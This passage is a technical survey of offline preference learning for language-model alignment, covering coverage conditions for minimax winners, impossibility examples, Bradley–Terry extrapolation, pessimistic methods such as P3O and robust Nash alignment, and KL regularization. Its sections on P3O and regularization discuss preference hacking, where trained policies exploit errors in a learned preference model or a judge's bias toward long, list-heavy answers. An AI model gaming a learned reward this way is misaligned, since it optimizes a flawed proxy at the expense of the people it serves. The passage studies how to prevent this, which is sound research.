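|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| World 2 | 50% | 0% | 75% |

In world 1, the policy that always gives a is a minimax winner, because a ties with b and beats d. In world 2, the policy that always gives b is a minimax winner. Each of these policies has a coverage coefficient of only 2. A preference model can also be exactly right on every pair that the data policy produces, and so have zero average error.

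The labels look the same in both worlds, so an algorithm has to choose its policy without knowing which world it is in. Let A, B and D be the weights it puts on a, b and d. Its shortfall is at least

- D/4 in either world, because a beats d by 0.25 in world 1 and b does so in world 2
- B/2 − A/4 in world 1, where the opponent is d
- A/2 − B/4 in world 2, where the opponent is again d.

The last two add up to (A + B)/4 = (1 − D)/4, so one of them is at least (1 − D)/8. The worst shortfall over the two worlds is therefore at least the larger of D/4 and (1 − D)/8. Both equal 1/12 when D = 1/3, and any other D makes one of them larger.

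The safest policy plays each response a third of the time, even though nobody has evaluated one of the three. Its shortfall is 1/12 in both worlds, which guarantees a win rate of 41.7%. No algorithm can guarantee more, however many labels it has. Always playing a has no shortfall in world 1 but a shortfall of 1/2 in world 2.

The unavoidable shortfall depends on the 75% figure. It would be zero at 100%, where an even mix of a and b would be a winner in both worlds, and at 50%, where d would be a winner in both. It is largest at about 71%, where it is 0.086.

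### Unilateral coverage

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, asked what a fixed dataset must contain for an algorithm to find an equilibrium of a zero-sum game. Their games can last several steps, while a preference game has only one. Let σ* and τ* be the two players' equilibrium strategies. The data cover a pair of strategies if they can include every combination of actions that the two strategies produce together. Cui and Du compare three conditions:

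- single strategy coverage, where the data cover (σ*, τ*)
- unilateral coverage, where the data cover (σ*, τ) and (σ, τ*) for every σ and every τ
- uniform coverage, where the data cover every combination of actions.

In a preference game, σ* and τ* are both the minimax winner, and a label on y against y' is also a label on y' against y. Unilateral coverage therefore means that the data compare every response the winner plays with every other response. With 100 responses, this requires 99 of the 4,950 pairs if the winner always gives the same response, and 294 if it mixes three. In world 1, the data compare a with every other response except d.

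Single strategy coverage is a weak condition in a preference game, because it concerns only the winner paired with itself. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is not enough, using two games with three options each. The data show only the second option against itself and the third against itself. Both tables are skew-symmetric, apart from two entries that don't affect the argument, so as preferences these data are comparisons of a response with itself, which are ties whatever people prefer. Any algorithm has a duality gap of at least 1 on the scale from −1 to 1 in at least one of the two games, which corresponds to a shortfall of 1/4.

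Zhong and colleagues also explain why unilateral coverage is enough. Suppose the data show how the second option does against every option, for both players. In their first game, these data confirm that the second option is a best response to itself, whatever the values of the four remaining entries.

In a general zero-sum game, showing that σ* is optimal takes data for both players, one set to show what σ* guarantees and the other to show that no strategy could guarantee more. In a preference game, no policy can guarantee more than 1/2, so a response that wins at least half the time against every other response is a minimax winner, regardless of how the other responses compare with each other.

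With finitely many labels, the accuracy depends on the least-compared pair that involves the equilibrium. If that pair has n* comparisons, Zhong and colleagues' bound on the duality gap in this example is proportional to 1/√(1 + n*). Extra labels on pairs that don't involve the equilibrium don't change the bound.

### In what sense the condition is necessary

Cui and Du prove that an algorithm can fail even if the data are missing only one deviation from equilibrium. In their example, each player has two options and the first player wants a high payoff.

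| | Second player's option 1 | Second player's option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player's option 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First player's option 2 | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is for both players to choose option 1 in game 1 and option 2 in game 2. The data contain every combination of options except the one that differs between the games, so the games look the same in the data. Any strategies chosen from the data therefore have a duality gap of at least 0.25 in at least one of the games, however large the dataset. If both players choose each option half the time, the gap is exactly 0.25 in both games.

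This result is about a class of games. If all we know is that the data lack at most one deviation, then every algorithm fails on some game in the class. The result doesn't imply that every dataset with a missing pair is useless. Cui and Du call unilateral coverage minimal because no weaker condition allows learning in every game that satisfies it. They add that there could be other minimal conditions, since two conditions can differ without either being weaker than the other.

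The harm from a missing pair depends on the winner. Suppose a single response w is the only minimax winner, and nobody has compared it with another response d. If the true preferences on that pair changed so that d always beat w, the data would stay the same, but w would have a shortfall of 1/2. Every other policy already had a positive shortfall before the change, so no policy is a minimax winner in both cases.

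If the winner is a mixture, the missing pair may not matter. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle with equal margins, so the winner plays each a third of the time, and a and b always beat d. Even if d always beats c, the winner beats d two thirds of the time, so the developer can confirm the winner without comparing c with d.

*Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) proves a bound that takes advantage of such cases. It depends on how well the data cover the equilibrium and one suitably chosen deviation, instead of the worst-covered deviation. In one of the paper's examples, each of the four single-player deviations lowers the payoff of the player who makes it by 0.25. Suppose the equilibrium makes up half the data and each deviation one thousandth. For a gap of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound from unilateral coverage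 requires 10 million samples. The paper's bound requires 20,000, because ruling out a bad deviation requires some observations of it, but only a few.

Another objection is that unilateral coverage refers to an equilibrium that nobody knows yet. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls the assumption circular for this reason and measures coverage relative to a known reference policy instead. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) calls unilateral coverage "practically unverifiable" in games with several players and conflicting equilibria. Some recent work on regularized games, such as *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), still relies on it.

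The objection is weaker for preference games. Once a developer has a candidate winner, they can easily check whether the data include comparisons between it and every other response. If so, and the candidate wins at least half the time against each, it is a winner. Planning the dataset is harder, because the developer doesn't know in advance which response will need these comparisons.

For a language model, the number of possible opponents is a bigger obstacle. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* measures unilateral coverage with a coefficient, the largest value of

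π(y)π*(y') / (μ(y)μ(y'))

over all responses y and y' and all allowed opponents π, where π* is the true winner. If the opponent may always give a response that μ produces once in a million samples, the coefficient is at least a million. The paper's bound on the gap is proportional to the coefficient divided by √n, so it says nothing until n is above about 10¹². Ye and colleagues prove a bound for fixed datasets with a similar coefficient, and conclude that it "probably explodes in realistic scenarios".

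### The impossibility theorem for preferences

The games of Cui and Du are not skew-symmetric, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that the problem remains in skew-symmetric games, even though skew symmetry halves the bound when the model's error is the same on every pair. The proof constructs two worlds with the same four responses, a, b, c and d. In both worlds a, b and c tie with each other, and the worlds differ only in how d does against them.

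| | d against a | d against b | d against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| World 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The data policy produces a and b with probability 1/C each, c the rest of the time, and never d. Always producing a is a minimax winner in world 1, and always producing b is one in world 2. Both policies have a coverage coefficient of C, which can be as low as 2. The algorithm is also given the fact that one of these two relations is the true one, which is far more information than a real developer would have.

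By the theorem, for any algorithm and any number of comparisons, the expected duality gap is at least 1/8 in one of the worlds. The paper measures the gap on the scale from −1 to 1, so this is a shortfall of 1/32 from a 50% win rate, which leaves a guaranteed win rate of at most 46.9%.

The same construction gives a stronger result. Suppose a policy π has a shortfall of at most s in both worlds.

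1. In world 1, c beats π by π(d)/2, so π(d) ≤ 2s.
2. In world 2, d beats π by (π(a) + π(c))/2, so π(a) + π(c) ≤ 2s.
3. In world 1, d beats π by (π(b) − π(c))/2, so π(b) ≤ π(c) + 2s, which is at most 4s by line 2.
4. The four probabilities sum to 1, so 1 ≤ 8s.

The shortfall is therefore at least 1/8 in one of the worlds, so no algorithm can guarantee a win rate above 37.5%. Playing b half the time, and c and d a quarter of the time each, guarantees 37.5%. The paper's figure for the shortfall is smaller because its proof uses a general inequality about telling two data distributions apart, which weakens the bound by a constant factor even when the distributions are identical.

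The problem gets worse with more candidates. Suppose 100 covered responses all tie with each other, and an unseen response d always loses to one of them and always beats the other 99. The one that beats d is a minimax winner, but the data don't show which one it is. An algorithm's best strategy is to play d just under half the time and split the rest equally among the covered responses, which guarantees a win rate of only about 25%.

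### Why a score avoids the problem

Huang and colleagues' guarantee for scores needs good coverage only of the policy chosen for comparison. Similarly, covering the optimal policy is enough in single-agent decision problems, as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) points out.

If preferences in the first example came from Bradley–Terry scores, the tie between a and b would mean their scores are equal. Then d would have to do equally well against both, which rules out worlds 1 and 2. If we also know that the data cover a winner, d's score can't be higher than the score a and b share, so a and b are both winners.

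When preferences come from a score for each response, a higher score means a higher win rate against every response. The response with the highest score is therefore both a minimax winner and the strongest opponent of any policy, so data that cover this winner also cover the strongest opponent. Under a general preference relation, the strongest opponent depends on the policy and may be missing from the data.

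Transitivity alone would rule out the two worlds. In world 1, a beats d and d beats b, so a would have to beat b. But transitivity doesn't limit how badly a can lose. If a wins 49% of the time against the winner w, and w is barely better than d, a could still lose to d every time. If scores determined the win rates, a would have to win at least 49% of the time against d too.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) proves a similar guarantee for scores fitted to comparisons. It measures coverage relative to a baseline policy, because comparisons give information only about score differences.

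The algorithm still has to avoid responses whose scores the data don't support. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) points out that a reward model could give an arbitrarily high score to a response that the data don't cover, and the trained policy would then always produce that response. The paper rules this out by assuming that scores are bounded, and notes that developers commonly clip or normalize them.

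Scores also let a model fill in missing pairs. If a beats b 75% of the time and b beats d two thirds of the time, the odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1 multiply to 6 to 1, so a beats d 86% of the time. Under a general preference relation, the win rate of a against d could be anything from 0 to 100%.

This works for any two responses connected by a chain of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry scores are identifiable exactly when such chains connect all the responses, a classical result that *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) cites. In the first example, no chain connects d to a or b, so d's score is unknown, but the developer doesn't need it.

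Longer chains give less precise estimates. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error on each pair by the sum of two terms. One reflects how well connected the whole set of comparisons is, and the other depends on the effective resistance between the two responses, with each comparison treated as an equal electrical resistor. A chain of ten links with 100 comparisons each has the same resistance as ten direct comparisons, and extra routes between the two responses lower the resistance. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) uses similar bounds to advise on which pairs to compare.

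Inferring win rates can take far fewer comparisons than measuring them directly. Suppose 100 responses are all about equally good, and annotators compare one of them with each of the other 99, 200 times each, for a total of 19,800 comparisons. The estimated win rate between any two of the other responses then has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Comparing every pair directly takes 495,000 comparisons to reach the same precision.

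For a general preference relation, comparing one response with all the others gives unilateral coverage if that response happens to be the winner. With scores, the developer can choose any response to compare with the others.

### What other shared structure restores

A model can allow cycles and still generalize from some pairs to others, as the feature-based model of Lee and colleagues does. In a simple version, the margin of y over y' is φ(y)ᵀMφ(y'), where φ(y) lists the k known features of y and M is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix with k(k − 1)/2 free entries. With ten features, M has 45 free entries, regardless of the number of responses.

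In the first example, suppose the features of d are the average of those of a and b. The margin of a over d is then half the margin of a over b, which is zero, so d must tie with both and the two worlds are impossible. But if d has a feature that a and b both lack, the tie between a and b gives no information about that feature, and both worlds are possible.

Zhong and colleagues work with features of pairs and measure this kind of coverage by what they call relative uncertainty. Let φ be the features of a pair, and let Λ be the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled pairs. The uncertainty of a pair is

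√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

which is small if the labelled pairs have varied in the same direction as φ. In a one-step game, relative uncertainty is the largest average of this quantity when one player plays an equilibrium strategy and the other may play anything. Zhong and colleagues bound the duality gap by a multiple of it, where the multiple grows with the number of features. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in every game, apart from that multiple. This is a version of unilateral coverage that counts directions in the feature space instead of pairs.

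Nika and colleagues assume that preferences come from a score that is linear in the features. Under this assumption, the relevant directions are the differences between two responses' features. With ten features, annotators could cover all of these directions by comparing ten suitable pairs many times each.

The assumed structure may be wrong for pairs that were never compared, where no data can correct it. Suppose a beats b, b beats d and d beats a, each 90% of the time, but annotators compare only a with b and b with d. A Bradley–Terry model fits both pairs perfectly. It multiplies the two odds of 9 to 1 to get 81 to 1, so it predicts that a beats d 98.8% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The model's minimax winner therefore always gives a, and its shortfall from the 50% guarantee is 0.4.

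A neural preference model also extrapolates to pairs that nobody has compared, but it learns its features from the labels, so the guarantees for known features don't directly apply. New comparisons between the learned winner and other responses can partly check this extrapolation. In this example, 20 labels comparing a with d would be enough to reveal the error, because the model predicts about 20 wins for a, while the true preference probability gives an expected two.

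## Allowing for uncertainty about the learned preferences

A developer who can't collect more labels can choose a policy that doesn't depend on P̂'s least certain predictions. The usual approach, pessimism, considers every preference relation that fits the data and picks the policy with the best worst case across them. This protects against responses that P̂ overrates for lack of data. But it can make the policy play responses that nobody has evaluated, and the main remedy gives up the guarantee against opponents that the data don't cover.

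### The best worst case

Ye and colleagues describe the procedure for a fixed dataset of n comparisons:

1. Fit P̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Add up the squared differences between P̂ and each candidate P over the compared pairs, and keep the candidates whose total is below a threshold. The threshold is proportional to ln(N/δ), where N is the number of candidates, and is high enough to keep P* with probability at least 1 − δ.
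3. Give each policy π a value V(π), its lowest win rate against any opponent under any remaining candidate.
4. Choose the policy with the highest value.

Their version also penalizes both players' KL divergence from a reference policy, which doesn't affect the reasoning below.

In the near tie from earlier, the winner of P̂ always plays b and guarantees only 45.1%, while the pessimistic policy plays b 51% of the time and a 49%, which guarantees 47.5%.

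Pessimism helps more when some pairs have few labels or none. In the next example, annotators have compared a with b often enough to determine the win rate exactly. They have compared a with z only 100 times and have never compared b with z.

| Pair | True win rate | Learned win rate | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| a against z | 51% | 49% | 39% to 59% |
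| b against z | 90% | 40% | 0% to 100% |

Under P̂, z beats both other responses, so the learned winner always plays z, which loses to b 90% of the time under the true preferences. The pessimistic policy plays a about 70% of the time and z about 30%. It wins at least 42% of the time under every table that fits the data, and at least 45% under the true table. It still plays z sometimes because z might beat a up to 61% of the time.

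### Only error at the true winner remains

Let π̃ be the pessimistic policy and π* a minimax winner of P*, and suppose that P* is among the remaining candidates.

1. V(π̃) is a minimum over a set that includes P*, so π̃ truly wins at least V(π̃) of the time against every opponent.
2. π̃ has the highest value of any policy, so V(π̃) ≥ V(π*).
3. V(π*) is the win rate of π* against some opponent π' under some candidate P. Since π* truly wins at least half the time against π', V(π*) ≥ 1/2 − [P*(π* ≻ π') − P(π* ≻ π')].
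4. The shortfall of π̃ is therefore at most the largest amount by which a remaining candidate underestimates π* against any opponent.

The bound for π̃ depends on π*, which is the same whatever model the developer fits, while the bound for the ordinary learned winner depends on how much the model overrates that winner. In the example with z, π* always plays a, and the worst remaining candidate underestimates π* by 12 points, so the bound guarantees π̃ a win rate of 38%.

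Theorem 1 of Ye and colleagues turns this argument into a number of labels. With probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall(π̃) ≤ 4√(2 ln(N/δ) × K/n),

where the shortfall includes the KL penalties. K is their coverage coefficient, the largest value over all opponents π' and candidates P of

(P(π* ≻ π') − P̂(π* ≻ π'))² / E[(P(y ≻ y') − P̂(y ≻ y'))²],

with y and y' drawn from the policies that produced the data. The numerator measures how much P and P̂ disagree about the true winner, and the denominator how much they disagree on typical labelled pairs. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, a shortfall of at most 0.05 takes about 215,000 labels if K is 1 and 21.5 million if K is 100.

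When both responses come from μ, K is at most C(π*) times the largest coefficient of any opponent, by the change of measure used earlier. K can be much smaller if the model class links unlabelled pairs to labelled ones, because candidates that agree on the labelled pairs also agree on the unlabelled pairs linked to them. Without such links, K is finite only if the data include comparisons of the true winner with every possible opponent, which is the unilateral coverage condition again.

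The argument also fails if the model class excludes P*. A Bradley–Terry class contains no cyclic preferences, so when the true preferences are cyclic, V(π̃) is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true win rate of π̃.

### An unseen response gets half the weight

The worst case includes opponents that the data don't cover, which can produce strange results. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses. Annotators always prefer y₁ to y₂, but nobody has compared y₃ with either, so its win rate against each could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

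Suppose a policy plays y₁ with probability A and y₃ with probability D. If y₁ always beats y₃, the policy's win rate against y₁ is A/2, because it wins only half of its ties. If y₃ always beats the others, the policy's win rate against y₃ is D/2. The guarantee is therefore at most the smaller of A/2 and D/2, which is largest when A and D are both one half. The policy with these probabilities wins at least 25% of the time under every table that fits the data, and no other policy guarantees as much. Pessimism is supposed to keep the policy away from poorly understood responses, but here it makes the policy play such a response half the time.

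How bad this is depends on γ, the true win rate of y₁ over y₃. When the policy plays y₁, an opponent that always plays y₁ wins half the time, and when the policy plays y₃, the opponent wins with probability γ. Its overall win rate is

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × γ = 1/4 + γ/2.

The paper gives 1/2 + γ/2, which counts the tie between y₁ and itself as a win for the opponent. If people always prefer y₁ to y₃, the correct figure is 75%, not 100%.

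Gupta and colleagues also write that the pessimistic policy can do arbitrarily badly against covered policies. Their example doesn't show this, but it would with more unseen responses. With 99 of them, the same reasoning gives y₁ and each unseen response a probability of 1%. If all the unseen responses are nonsense, y₁ beats this policy 99.5% of the time. A language model has far more unseen responses than that, and most of them are worthless.

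Pessimism about scores doesn't have this problem. In the worst case, an unseen response has a low score, so the policy avoids it. In a preference game, the opponent can also play the unseen response, and in the worst case it beats every other response. The policy can then protect itself only by playing the same response and tying.

### Limiting the opponents

Gupta and colleagues propose taking the worst case only over opponents that the data cover. In their example, this limits the opponent to y₁ and y₂. The best policy then always plays y₁, which guarantees a 50% win rate.

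For larger problems they define a set of covered policies. For any two policies in the set, the mean squared difference between two remaining candidates, on pairs drawn from those policies, is at most C times the mean squared difference on pairs drawn from μ. (This C is a limit the developer chooses, not the coverage coefficient of the earlier sections.) A policy qualifies if it is never more than √C times as likely as μ to give any response. Let ε be the largest mean absolute difference between two remaining candidates on pairs from μ. Gupta and colleagues prove that their restricted pessimistic policy wins at least

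1/2 − 2√(Cε)

of the time against every covered opponent. The proof follows the four lines above, with π* replaced by the true winner of the game in which both players must choose covered policies.

The factor of 2 can be removed. Two win rates differ by at most 1, so the square of their difference is no larger than the difference itself, and the mean squared difference is at most ε. The guaranteed win rate is then 1/2 − √(Cε). For C = 25 and ε = 0.001, it rises from 18% to 34%. It would be 49.5% if the candidates differed by exactly 0.001 on every pair, but a small average also allows a few large differences.

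With C = 25, the covered opponents include any procedure that draws five responses from μ and returns one of them by any rule. A policy that always gives the same response is covered only if μ produces that response at least 20% of the time. When responses are long, μ usually produces none of them that often, so the guarantee applies only to opponents that spread their probability over many responses.

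The guarantee no longer covers other opponents. If people prefer y₃ to y₁, a policy that always plays y₁ loses to y₃ every time, whereas the unrestricted pessimistic policy still wins 25% of the time. The restricted version is the better choice if the developer has reason to believe that unseen responses are mostly bad, which is probably true when μ is already a competent model. But the data don't show that unseen responses are bad, and a newer model might well produce good responses that μ almost never does.

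### Counting uncovered opponents at their true strength

Iterative χPO, mentioned earlier, has a guarantee that holds against all opponents but depends on how strong the uncovered ones are. It fits a single preference model by least squares, rather than constructing a set of candidates, and then improves the policy over many rounds. In each round, it scores responses by their predicted margin against a response drawn from the current policy. It then shifts the policy towards higher-scoring responses, with penalties for moving far from the reference policy or the previous round's policy. It outputs a policy chosen at random from all the rounds.

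The bound on the duality gap is the sum of two terms. The first is a statistical error multiplied by B, a limit on the opponents' chi-squared divergence. The second is the extra strength of the best opponent outside that limit. The bound holds for every B, so the smallest total applies. The example below uses invented numbers, including a statistical error of 0.001, and ignores constants.

| Limit B | Extra strength | B × statistical error | Total |
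|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The gap is then at most about 0.09. On this bound's scale of −1 to 1, that corresponds to a worst win rate of about 48%. The developer doesn't have to find the best B, since the algorithm never uses it.

In the example with y₃, suppose the policy has learned to play y₁. If y₃ truly loses to y₁, the strongest opponent is already covered, so the extra strength is zero and the bound is good. If y₃ always beats y₁, the extra strength is at its maximum for every finite B, because no opponent within that limit can play y₃. The developer can't tell which case applies. This bound still improves on the restricted guarantee because it degrades gradually when uncovered opponents are only slightly stronger than covered ones. Its algorithm also needs only ordinary regression, while searching over every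 remaining candidate is impractical for a language model.

### P3O, a practical approximation

Algorithms for the ordinary minimax winner usually train a policy against itself, which works because the two players have the same problem. With pessimism, the opponent's side also chooses the preference table, so the symmetry disappears. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, P3O, therefore trains a policy and a preference model against each other:

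- The policy changes to raise its predicted win rate against an opponent, which is a moving average of its own past versions.
- The preference model starts as P̂ and changes to lower that win rate, with a penalty for departing from P̂ on pairs like those in the data.

If a response wins only because of predictions that the data don't support, the preference model can lower its win rate while still fitting the data almost as well. A variant called PRPO does the same with Bradley–Terry scores.

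The theorem doesn't carry over to P3O. P3O's objective is an upper bound on the intended one, so raising the bound needn't raise the intended objective. P3O also has a setting that approximates the restriction by tying the opponent to the data policy, but the language-model experiments set it to zero because the data and reference policies were similar. These experiments therefore test pessimism against the policy's own past versions and hardly test the restriction.

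A smaller experiment does test the restriction, using exhaustive search over three responses with 500 comparisons. In the main case, the true winner plays y₃ 10% of the time, but the data policy rarely produces y₃. The restricted version performed consistently well in this case, particularly when y₃ was almost absent from the data. But the performance measure excluded any opponent that the data policy produced less than 5% of the time, which favors a method that also excludes such opponents. When y₃ was truly good, a few comparisons could be enough for the ordinary winner of P̂ to do well.

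### Summaries, helpful answers and the judge's preferences

Gupta and colleagues tested P3O on two tasks. For summarizing Reddit posts, they trained a policy with 770 million parameters and a preference model with 3 billion. For helpful dialogue, both models had 8 billion. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged each pair of responses in both orders.

They compared P3O with three methods without pessimism. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, REINFORCE maximizes a learned score, and Nash-EMA looks for the minimax winner of P̂ with KL regularization. The table uses each method's best version and shows how often P3O won.

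| Opponent of P3O | Summarization | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 63% | 54% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% |
| PRPO | 53% | 59% |

The other methods also showed clearer signs of exploiting their models. On summarization, the predicted win rate of weakly regularized REINFORCE over the reference policy stayed close to 100% while the judge's verdicts on its summaries got steadily worse. DPO, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA all wrote longer summaries than those in the data, while P3O and PRPO settled at the average length of the summaries annotators had preferred. On helpfulness, answers from REINFORCE and Nash-EMA were 40% to 50% longer than those from P3O and PRPO. Nearly all of REINFORCE's answers and more than half of Nash-EMA's were lists. When a user in one dialogue thanked the assistant for a photo of a lake, Nash-EMA replied with a paragraph about the Caspian Sea, while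 P3O replied, "You're welcome. I'm glad I could help."

Nash-EMA nevertheless beat P3O 67% of the time on helpfulness. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a bias shared by the judge and the preference model, which both favored long answers with many lists. When they told the judge to prefer answers that are helpful but not overly verbose, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA.

The judge's instructions may have affected the summarization results in the other direction. The judge was told to act as a rater who "prefers very short and high quality summaries", and P3O wrote shorter summaries than its rivals, so its advantage depends partly on what the judge was told about length. The clearer finding is that pessimism reduced the drift towards long answers. New human comparisons would be needed to show whether the people who supplied the labels would prefer the result.

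It is also unclear whether pessimism works by keeping the policy close to the reference. P3O used a KL coefficient of 0.00001, compared with 0.1 for the best REINFORCE run on summarization and 1 for the best DPO run. The paper's text says REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy than P3O on summarization, but the caption of the corresponding plot says the opposite.

### Robust Nash alignment

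Ahmed and colleagues start from the same best-worst-case problem, but their candidate set contains every table P whose KL divergence from P̂, summed over all pairs, is at most ρ. If this set contains P*, the solution's true win rate against any opponent is at least the value of the robust game, apart from the KL penalties. Whoever applies the method chooses ρ, either from statistical bounds or to allow for changes in the user population.

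By Pinsker's inequality, every table in this set is within √(ρ/2) of P̂ on every pair. The ordinary winner of P̂ therefore guarantees a win rate of at least 1/2 − √(ρ/2), which is 40% for ρ = 0.02, and the robust policy's guarantee is at least as high.

A single budget for all pairs gives a weak guarantee when there are many responses and the errors are small. Suppose 100 responses all tie under P̂, and every true win rate is 5 points away from 50%. The divergences of the 4,950 pairs add up to about 24.8, so ρ must be at least that large for the set to contain P*. But an adversary could use the whole budget on the 99 pairs that involve one opponent, and move each of them by 34 points. The best guarantee is then a win rate of about 16.5%, while the simple bound for a maximum error of 0.05 guarantees 45%.

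Solving the robust game exactly is also difficult, because finding the worst table and opponent together can be computationally intractable. Ahmed and colleagues replace the hard limit on divergence with a penalty and prove that their algorithm converges for this easier problem. Unless an additional condition holds, the guarantee has to allow for an error of at least ρ/(4τ), where τ is the KL coefficient. Their first experiment uses ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, which makes that error at least 1 and the guarantee empty. They say the experiments don't verify the theory.

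The first experiment uses 60 artificial cycles of three responses, where one preference is very slight and the other two are strong. When the training and testing budgets matched, the robust policy had a better worst case than the ordinary winner in all 60. At ρ = 0.2, the average improvement was 0.031, which was 96% of the possible improvement. The motivation is that a small error can reverse the slight preference, but as the near tie showed, such a reversal does the ordinary winner very little harm. The budgets tested were more than 30 times the size needed for a reversal, so most of the benefit probably comes from protection against much larger errors.

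Training with too large a budget can make the policy worse than the ordinary winner. The policy trained for ρ = 0.4 did worse on average when the actual budget was 0.05 or 0.1.

In the second experiment, three simulated groups of annotators compared continuations of movie reviews. The training table weighted the groups equally, and the test tables used other weights. In every setting, the robust policy beat or tied with the ordinary one under at least 76.6% of the test tables. This share doesn't show how much the robust policy won by, and it may reflect something besides robustness. No policy can beat an exact minimax winner for equal weights when the weights are equal, and small changes in the weights should help and hurt a rival about equally often. Shares as high as 98.6% near equal weights suggest that the baseline, which was trained with a KL penalty, wasn't an exact winner, or that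 many of the results were ties.

The third experiment trained a summarizer with 1.5 billion parameters, using the existing pairwise model PairRM as P̂. Three language models that had no part in the training judged 1,000 pairs of summaries for each of two budgets. In five of the six combinations of judge and budget, the judge preferred the robust policy's summaries in 57.7% to 73.2% of pairs. In the sixth, the judge was evenly split. This is better evidence that the method helps when preferences change, but the robust version also trained against a different kind of opponent, which could explain part of the gain. PairRM's preferences were cyclic in only 1.4% of triples of these summaries, so the ability to handle cycles may have mattered little.

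### Doubly robust alignment

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) allows for errors in another way. Its method is consistent, meaning that its error vanishes with enough data, if either the preference model or the reference policy is correctly specified.

The standard way to obtain this property is to correct the model's predictions with reweighted labels. Suppose that the reference policy μ produced the data, and let o be 1 if the annotator preferred y to y' and 0 otherwise. An estimate of the win rate of π over μ is then

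P̂(π ≻ μ) + the average over the data of (π(y)/μ(y)) × (o − P̂(y ≻ y')).

If P̂ is correct, the second term averages to zero even when the developer has the wrong probabilities for μ. If those probabilities are correct, the second term cancels the error in P̂ on average.

This protects only the win rate over the reference policy, not a minimax winner's guarantee against every opponent. Correcting the win rate against another opponent π' requires a second weight, π'(y')/μ(y'), and this reweighting also fails when π' produces responses that μ rarely or never gives.

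Even a perfect estimate of the win rate over μ can lead to the wrong policy. In the earlier example with five responses, if μ gives all five equally often, the policy with the highest win rate over μ always answers b and has a shortfall of 0.4.

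## Keeping the policy close to a reference policy

Developers usually train a language model with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty limits how often the learned winner can give a response that P̂ overrates. It can also make the shortfall proportional to the square of P̂'s error, which is much smaller than the error itself. But that shortfall includes the penalties, so a policy can have almost no shortfall and still lose nearly every comparison with some response that the reference policy rarely gives.

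### The regularized game

Let ref(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives response y. In the regularized game, the payoff of π against π' is

J(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − KL(π ‖ ref)/η + KL(π' ‖ ref)/η.

As before, η is 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty. The game penalizes each player for its own divergence from the reference policy, so it is symmetric and its value is still 1/2. In this section, π̂ and π* are the winners of the regularized game under P̂ and P*. The regularized shortfall is 1/2 minus the lowest payoff of π̂ against any opponent under P*.

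Against a fixed opponent, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to ref(y) times the exponential of η times its win rate. Since π̂ is the best reply to itself under P̂,

π̂(y) = ref(y) × exp(ηP̂(y ≻ π̂)) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(ηP̂(y' ≻ π̂)) over responses y' drawn from ref. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the exponential and Z both lie between 1 and e^η. Therefore

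e^(−η) ≤ π̂(y)/ref(y) ≤ e^η.

This is the limit from Wu and colleagues mentioned earlier, and it holds however wrong P̂ is. If ref is also the data policy, the coverage coefficient C(π̂) is an average of these ratios, so it is at most e^η. A tighter limit is (e^η + 2 + e^(−η))/4, because the largest ratio is at most e^η times the smallest and the ratios average 1 under ref. The tighter limit is 1.27 for η = 1 and about 5,500 for η = 10.

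The earlier examples with 1,000 equally likely responses show which errors the penalty helps with. In one, the model wrongly predicts that z beats every other response, and in the other, that u loses to every other response. Suppose the remaining 999 responses in each example tie with each other.

| η | Probability of z under π̂ | True shortfall with z | True shortfall with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.001 | 0.50 |
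| 10 | 13% | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 96% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

These are ordinary shortfalls, without penalties. A strong penalty removes almost all the damage from the overrated response, since π̂ can't play it much more often than ref does. It doesn't reduce the damage from the underrated response, which π̂ should play far more often than ref does.

### How far the learned winner moves

Let E be the largest error in P̂'s prediction of π*'s win rate against any single response. *Beyond Pessimism* proves that the two players' policies together move by at most 2ηE when P̂ replaces P*. The distance here is the sum of the absolute changes in the responses' probabilities. In a preference game both players use the same policy, so π̂ is within ηE of π*. The proof is short in this case:

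1. Let d(y) = π̂(y) − π*(y), and let D be the sum of |d(y)|. By the exponential form, log π̂(y) − log π*(y) equals η[P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P*(y ≻ π*)] plus a constant.
2. Multiply both sides by d(y) and add up over all responses. The constant disappears because the changes sum to zero. The left side becomes KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π̂), which is at least D² by Pinsker's inequality.
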